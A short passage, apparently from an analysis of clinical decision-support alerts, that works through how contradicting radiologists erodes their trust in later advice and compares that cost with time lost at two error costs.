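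Suppose each contradiction makes a radiologist slightly more likely to dismiss later advice, so that 50 contradictions lead to one error that the advice would otherwise have corrected. This adds 0.02 to α regardless of what an error costs, because the loss is itself an error. Lost time adds another 0.10 when an error costs $160, but only 0.001 when it costs $16,000, for totals of 0.12 and 0.021. For the most serious diagnoses, a hospital would therefore learn more about α by tracking whether its physicians still act on correct warnings than by timing how long they take to read them.
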